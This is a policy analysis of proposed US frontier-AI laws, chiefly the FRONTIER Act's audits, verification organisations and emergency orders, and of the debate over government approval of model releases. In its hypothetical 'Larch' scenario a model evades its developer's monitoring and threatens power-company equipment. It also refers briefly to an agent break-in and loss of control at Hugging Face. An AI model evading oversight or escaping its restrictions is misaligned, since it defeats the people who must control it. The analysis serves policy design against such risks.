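
Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a broader draft that also covered workforce training and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

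The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
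| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuous assessment |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to enter a higher tier. A start-up that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable the model was.

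The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This seems a mistake for the computing threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model could eventually be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The bill directs officials to take such improvements into account but does not let them respond by covering smaller models.

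### The yearly audit and the IVO

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a developer could still pass by following a weak framework that met them.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to unredacted records and staff interviews, but the developer can make her read the records on its premises and forbid her to take notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of her report within 30 days, justify the redactions, and give the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

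An IVO has a harder job, because it judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so on a simple reading it passes only if its expected benefits exceed $10 billion. The test therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the IVO has to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, probably from the developer's own forecasts.

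IVOs would have stronger rights than the private assessors of 2026. A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. It could impose only security rules narrowly designed to protect secrets, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its work. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the text, as OpenAI did with the report on the Hugging Face break-in.

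The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. This gives an IVO a good reason to put its concerns in writing, and perhaps to include weak ones to protect itself. Courts could hold an IVO liable for a catastrophe only in cases of wilful misconduct. The developer chooses its IVO from those with a licence.

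After each report, the developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. The bill requires the developer to reply but does not clearly require it to follow the recommendations. The government's power to stop a model depends on an IVO determining that the model's inadequate precautions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The IVO must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of that finding.

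### From an IVO's finding to a judge

Suppose Larch's developer is now a very large developer and uses a new version of Larch internally to maintain software for power companies. On day 0, the developer's IVO determines that Larch has been evading the developer's monitoring and could soon shut down equipment at several of these power companies, causing more than $1 billion of damage. The IVO refers the case on day 3.

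The secretary doesn't have to act on a referral, but in this case takes it seriously. On **day 5** the secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it. The developer offers to improve its monitoring, but the secretary decides this is not enough.

On **day 7** the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It bars the developer from releasing Larch or using it on any system connected to a customer, but lets other internal work continue. Unless it provides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned versions of Larch and later models trained largely on Larch's outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by changing the model slightly.

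The developer has ten days to request a hearing and requests one on **day 12**. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The developer is entitled to see all the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. The developer argues that the IVO's tests gave Larch passwords it would never have in practice. A hearing officer chosen by the secretary hears the case, and the secretary upholds the order on **day 40**.

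A provisional order normally ends after 45 days, which would be day 52. A decision after a hearing moves the end date up to seven days after the decision, which here is day 47. On **day 45** the secretary issues a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, until day 135, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

On day 46 the developer sues in the federal district court in Washington, the only court that can hear the case. The judge must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force meanwhile, because the judge can suspend or cancel it only after finding it arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges usually check whether the official considered the evidence and explained the decision, rather than substituting their own view. If the secretary reasonably estimated a 40 per cent chance of an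 attack and the judge would have estimated 10 per cent, the order would probably survive. Either side could then appeal.

A developer that disobeyed the order would be fined up to $10 million a day, or about $300 million a month, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the EU's capped fine, this fine would keep growing for as long as the developer disobeyed.

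### The limits of emergency orders

The weakest part of this procedure is the period before the final order. Larch's developer waited 39 days for access to a judge. Until then, a court could hear only claims that this part of the law, or the secretary's authority under it, violated the Constitution. If the secretary lifted a provisional order before making it final, no court could ever review the evidence. The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, and an emergency order of that length could end without ordinary review.

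In other respects, the bill would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June. Unlike the letter Anthropic received, an emergency order under the bill must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer can ask the secretary to lift it, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an export letter sent for that reason. Officials might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as a smaller threat to national security. The rule would also do little to prevent informal requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

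The secretary can issue an emergency order only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But developers must report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, summarizes the difference: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". For example, if a model could help criminals steal $100 million from one bank after another, the secretary might be unable to stop it, because no single theft would be large enough.

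Trahan proposed revisions in November that address two of these weaknesses. The government would assign evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, instead of letting developers choose their own. It could also issue corrective orders. These would be most useful when an IVO finds a serious fault that is not yet an emergency, since the July text leaves the developer largely free to reject the IVO's advice. Their value would depend on how strong the evidence must be and how quickly a developer could appeal.

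### Other proposals in Congress

Three other members of the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so it is too early to say whether the bill's emergency power would be easier to use than the FRONTIER Act's.

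The two proposals differ on state law. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the act targets. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. California's whistleblower protection might survive, because it falls outside the three subjects, and the July text offers no replacement.

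Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, including third-party evaluations and attempts to find a model's vulnerabilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers would not be able to deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria.

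Kwon and Casper's account suggests a weaker condition, under which a developer must submit its model for testing but a bad result might not be enough to keep the model off the market. They describe one provision that would make developers take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and another that would ban deployment by those that don't comply. The purposes listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) fit this reading, because they concern giving Congress the data it needs to regulate. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also produce a plan recommending standards, certification and licensing requirements, so full approval regulation might need a second law.

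| | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act outline | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | An auditor and, for the largest developers, an IVO | The developer, with outside checks | The Department of Energy, with third parties |
| Does release depend on evaluation? | No | The sponsors' statement mentions no such condition | Yes, at least on taking part |
| What could stop a model | An emergency order | An emergency power, not yet drafted in full | A ban on deployment by developers that don't comply |

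The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks.

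Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

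None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so any that don't pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

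### Models used only inside the developer

An AI model used only by its developer may never be sold, but lawmakers have often assumed that a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can also have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to company systems. The last row of this table adds the FRONTIER Act, which came after their January 2026 comparison.

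| Rules | Do they reach a model used only internally? | What prompts a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Partly. Frameworks and quarterly summaries cover internal use, but public model reports are due only on external deployment | The calendar, and changes that meet the developer's own criteria |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear. The Act exempts research but also mentions a developer's "own use"; the Code covers a model's whole life | Changes in computing power or tools, or reason to think the earlier safety argument no longer holds, as the developer judges it |
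| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | On paper. Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban applies only to external deployment | No specific change to a model; officials update their plan for Congress each year |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large and very large developers. Emergency orders can reach any frontier developer's internal use | The IVO's judgement, or an order from the Under Secretary |

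SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer might reasonably disagree with officials about whether it covers 50 engineers using a model every day, or one agent running the company's training experiments.

Gradual change is another problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to meet the developer's own criteria for a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary should cover the model, but officials would still have only the developer's description of it.

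Officials may not know which developers to ask. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let them demand a model's weights, but they might have no reason to suspect that a company had a model if it had never released one. New York's register helps identify companies but doesn't list their internal models.

The FRONTIER Act regulates internal use more strongly, because an IVO must assess it and the secretary can stop it. But the bill defines a "substantial modification" in terms of changes to how a developer deploys a model, and "deploy" means giving a third party access. Retraining an internal agent or giving it new permissions therefore doesn't seem to count. The IVO must file a new report within seven days if it determines that such a change has made its earlier conclusion wrong, but the bill doesn't require the developer to tell the IVO about each change. An IVO would be wise to ask for a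 running list of internal models, with their tools and permissions. Only very large developers need an IVO, so the start-up with no sales could use a highly capable model internally without one.

A rule requiring a new assessment after every change would be unworkable for a developer that retrains its models daily. Kwon and Casper also warn that strict rules could burden legitimate research, while loose ones would let companies describe ordinary business use as research. It might be more practical to require a new assessment when an internal model gains a particular power, such as unrestricted internet access or the ability to start training runs. The EU's code already treats new tools as a reason to reassess.

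If the FRONTIER Act had been law at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. An IVO could have demanded the records that outside investigators saw only by invitation, and the Under Secretary could have ordered a new assessment. But the secretary could have suspended internal use of the models only after finding that they posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Preventing the break-in would have been harder still, because someone outside the company would have had to examine the agents' internet restrictions before they failed.

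## Which body should have the final say

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), as of early December 2026, three bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous AI model. Two are a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which now has a draft text. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. People who follow the subject closely still disagree about whether the government should have this power. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published opposite answers.

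### Four answers

Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for leaving the decision with the developer. He compares AI models with software and publishing rather than with drugs. American law mostly lets people publish first and holds them liable afterwards for fraud, defamation or incitement. Castro would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, more money to test models in partnership with developers. He would also put more effort into repairing insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI.

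The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that a power of approval would probably lead to industry capture and to officials punishing companies they dislike. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published on Cato's site after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued for light-touch rules, partly because any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

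OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives private assessors a larger role within a federal framework. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would examine the most advanced developers periodically. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would also have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would make the final decision after publishing CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

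In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports "parts of" the bill, so its support may not extend to emergency orders. Audits may begin before any law passes, since Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

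In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should require AI models to be vetted before release, as it does for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Either CAISI or licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would judge whether a model was safe, and a model that failed could not be released. A company that holds back a doubtful model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but a rule that binds both removes much of the pressure to release.

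The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Developers would not need permission for an ordinary release.

Anthropic (2026) takes a similar approach in its Advanced AI Framework, which asks the government to take the power to block or deter dangerous releases, including Anthropic's own. In one version, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

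- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, with faster procedures in an emergency.

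Suppose outside testers conclude that Larch, the invented model from earlier, is dangerous, but its developer still wants to release it.

| Proposal | What happens to Larch | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Castro | Government testers warn the developer, which can release Larch and face lawsuits if it causes harm | Developer |
| OpenAI | The developer publishes the warning and its response, and can then release Larch | Developer |
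| Sexton | Larch stays unreleased unless it passes a later review | CAISI or a licensed assessor |
| Center for American Progress | The government can suspend Larch for a limited time | The government at first, then a court or possibly Congress |
| Anthropic, with court enforcement | An agency sues to block Larch, or acts first in an emergency and then defends its action in court | A court |

OpenAI's blueprint would make a reckless release more embarrassing, but it leaves the decision with the developer. It also says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules for AI. Those two positions are compatible only if the rules say clearly when a developer must not release a model, which the blueprint doesn't specify.

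On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask for a licence or a veto over each release. Their letter is compatible with Sexton's plan, a temporary power to restrict models, or fines for breaking the standards.

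Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report on Senate negotiations. The draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, which the letter opposes.

### Why approval worked for medicines

Supporters of approval often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a comparison Castro rejects. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines it more closely and defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A firm follows the regulator's testing rules because it needs the results to get approval. It also tests more than it otherwise would, because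 the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm does.

A developer that needs proof before it can release a model can't leave the investigating to the regulator. This partly answers a worry raised by Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a developer investigates less as the regulator learns more. Drug companies also make more profit from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers, which replace their models every few months, would have a similar motive.

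Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that let this system work for medicines. Frontier AI meets some of them only in part.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A particular molecule | A model whose risks can change with further training or new tools |
| Known firms | A sponsor that submits the evidence and answers for it | A few known developers, but many others who modify and deploy their models |
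| Measurable harm | Decades of research on dangers such as liver damage, and large trials | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside statisticians | Private tests, which developers may document poorly |
| Visible development | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies make unapproved sales hard to hide | Large training runs need data centres that outsiders might detect; small changes are harder to see |

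Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the measurement of harm the greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers, but AI testers may not think of the one that matters. They compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The case for regulatory approval is stronger for hacking than for loss of control, even though loss of control could do more damage. An evaluator can count the hacking tasks that a model completes, so a regulator could set a pass mark in advance, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape its developer's control.

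Drug approval in the United States also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not keep a new one off the market. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that a drug was effective. Regulatory crises led to these changes, and advances in pharmacology and statistics made them workable. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. They admit that this is a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first catastrophe.

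### Can the harm be undone?

If a developer can withdraw a model quickly and compensate anyone it has harmed, there is less reason to require approval. A developer can withdraw a model quickly when it runs on the developer's own servers, as happened with Fable 5, but withdrawal doesn't repair harm already done or delete weights that people have downloaded.

Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent to the worst accidents. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that causes $2 trillion of damage. It can pay at most a quarter of that, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it only about a quarter as careful as it should be. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology that takes its title from OpenAI's blueprint, points out that holding a company liable after a biological attack or a loss of control does not undo the event.

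Castro's best reply is that American approval can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world, because developers abroad will publish the weights of similar models. That is probably true of many abilities, but a delay can still be useful. Sexton proposes a staged release that gives trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. If foreign models catch up six months later, the defenders will have had six months to find and repair weaknesses, which Castro also wants.

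Regulators also need to keep checking AI models after approving their release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that approves an AI model on the promise of more testing should therefore be able to suspend it if the developer breaks that promise.

A rule about release also misses dangers from internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicines, since a drug that never reaches the market poses little danger. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

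### Who knows enough to decide?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse a release. Developers know their models best, and Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He gives this as a reason why Anthropic favoured transparency laws until recently.

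The government also has knowledge and equipment that developers lack. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers. Khan replies that these advantages are a reason for officials to evaluate models themselves. Officials would still need access to the models, testing methods and people with the right experience, but the government could acquire all three.

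Money is one obstacle. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year, CAISI's budget of $15 million would be $750,000 per model, even if the centre spent it all on evaluating them. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, or $5 million per model. Both budgets are small compared with the resources for bank supervision, for which American government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

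Hiring is harder to fix. OpenAI proposes faster recruitment, competitive pay and temporary government posts for AI researchers. Khan points out that most people with the right experience have worked for the developers they would have to judge, and that faster hiring doesn't close the gap in pay. She recommends cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules.

IVOs could probably pay staff more than government could, but developers would fund them, and they would find it harder to get classified information. Private assessors are most useful when there is too much work for officials to handle, as in the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. Khan thinks that with only about five developers to evaluate, government evaluators might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. That argument would weaken if the number of models or important changes to them grew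 quickly.

Building this capacity takes time under any of the proposals. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, and might have to use it before the new evaluators were ready to advise.

### Does delay cost more than error?

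Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers often release models months apart. Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Sexton, who favours approval, concedes that agencies can be slow and cites a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the FDA approved it in 2026.

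These figures probably exaggerate the delay that AI developers would face. Carpenter and Ezell write that the main cost of approval is the experiments a firm must run, not the agency's decision. Drug trials take years partly because researchers have to watch what happens to patients, whereas an evaluator can run many AI tests in days or weeks. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 each lasted less than three weeks, although neither was an ordinary review.

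Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a month's review costs a developer and its customers $200 million. A review that might prevent a $1 trillion disaster pays for itself if its chance of preventing the disaster is at least 1 in 5,000. If the worst plausible damage is $10 billion, the chance has to be at least 1 in 50. This supports compulsory review of the few models that could cause a catastrophe, but not of every new model.

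Review backlogs could be a bigger problem than the tests. Suppose developers submit ten models in one quarter and CAISI can finish six reviews by the legal deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers release the other four without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Under a strict approval rule with no deadline, the four models could wait indefinitely.

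An extension seems the best of these options, provided it has an end date and the government has to explain why it needs more time. The review period should start only when CAISI has the access and files it needs, so that a developer can't use up the time by providing them late.

### Would large firms gain?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable even if the proposal is good, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones.

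The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups would fall well below these thresholds. Unlike the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the proposal would cover a company that spent heavily but had no sales.

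An exemption for small companies stops helping a company once it outgrows the threshold. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the leading developers. Whether this keeps competitors out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint doesn't specify either. If the government paid for a company's first review, the cost would be a smaller barrier.

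The largest firms could gain more from helping to design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure also defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs the developers' technical knowledge, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over what they contain.

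OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan writes that if Congress cancelled those rules before CAISI could do its new job, developers would for a time face neither state rules nor CAISI oversight. Anthropic opposes replacing state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

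Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval is probably easier to run when an industry has only a few large firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. A regulator might then do little to help new competitors, even if no company had captured it. Careful drafting may not remove this problem.

### Would a government abuse the power?

The events of 2026 make this objection stronger than it was when people first proposed licences. Castro asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department if officials could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial models. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. Such demands would also make Castro's comparison with publishing much stronger, because the government would be controlling opinions rather than tools for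 hacking.

The need for future approvals, which keeps drug companies cooperative, could make this worse. A developer that needs approval for its next model has good reason to accept an improper demand about the current one and to keep quiet about it.

However, the American government already had considerable influence over releases without a licensing law. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but concludes that the informal system is worse. Under a law passed by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons, hear criticism and appeals, and stay within the powers it gave them. In June they did little of this. Leaving the law as it is would not leave the decision entirely to developers, so the useful comparison is between government power with and without legal limits.

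A new law would reduce abuse only if it also limited the older powers. If export controls and government contracts remained available for the same purpose, a president could use whichever had the fewest safeguards. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to every restriction on a model, whichever power the government uses.

Anthropic's list of four violations goes further, because the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would make a political attack on a company difficult. It could also leave officials unable to act if a qualified evaluator, with enough time and access, missed a danger that the government's own experts had found. Random assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases, would not prevent honest mistakes. A safer compromise would let the agency act on its own evidence for a few weeks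 in an emergency, and then require it to persuade a judge.

### What would make the decision legitimate

A developer will sometimes lose money because of a decision it thinks is wrong, and the public will sometimes have to accept a release it fears. Both have more reason to accept the result if they can see how the government reached it. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody knew the requirements for releasing a model, and that even the administration did not seem to know what it would accept.

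Published criteria would fix much of this. As De Mooy's encryption example shows, the government can publish a threshold while keeping its test secret. It would have to revise the threshold as models and defences improved. Khan points to the ordinary American procedure for changing binding rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains its decision. This process is slow, but it makes it harder for a company or a politician to change the rule privately.

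**Written reasons** let others check whether the government treats similar models alike. Anthropic wants all models of equal capability to face the same standard. If officials restrict one model because of a flaw that its competitors share, they should have to explain why they treated it differently. The public version could omit details that would help an attacker, but a judge should be able to read them.

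Time limits should apply to restrictions as well as to reviews. Sexton proposes that any decision to block or release a model be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Under one of Anthropic's options, an emergency measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The burden of proof would then stay with the government rather than fall on the developer.

Appeals have to be faster than an ordinary lawsuit. A court is better suited than Congress to a dispute about one model because it can hear evidence from both sides and order a remedy. The congressional override that the Center for American Progress mentions would make more sense for a long restriction or one that affected many models.

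The people who test a model should also be separate from those who decide what to do about it. Otherwise, an official who wants to block a model or help a favoured company could choose a test that gives the result they want. Under the MONITOR Act, IVOs would test models and the government would decide whether they could be released. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would do the testing and the commerce secretary could block a release, so the separation would depend on how well the law protected the evaluators from the secretary.

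Choosing a different agency would not by itself separate the two jobs. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants civilian experts at CAISI to oversee the safety of frontier models, while the White House chose the National Security Agency. Civilian scientists might publish more of their work, but a minister could still pressure them.

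Separation also has a drawback, because a minister who did not run the tests may not understand the results. The testers could reduce both problems by publishing their conclusion, with any dangerous details removed, before the minister decides. A minister who rejected the published conclusion, for example to block a safe model for political reasons or to release a dangerous one, would then have to explain why.
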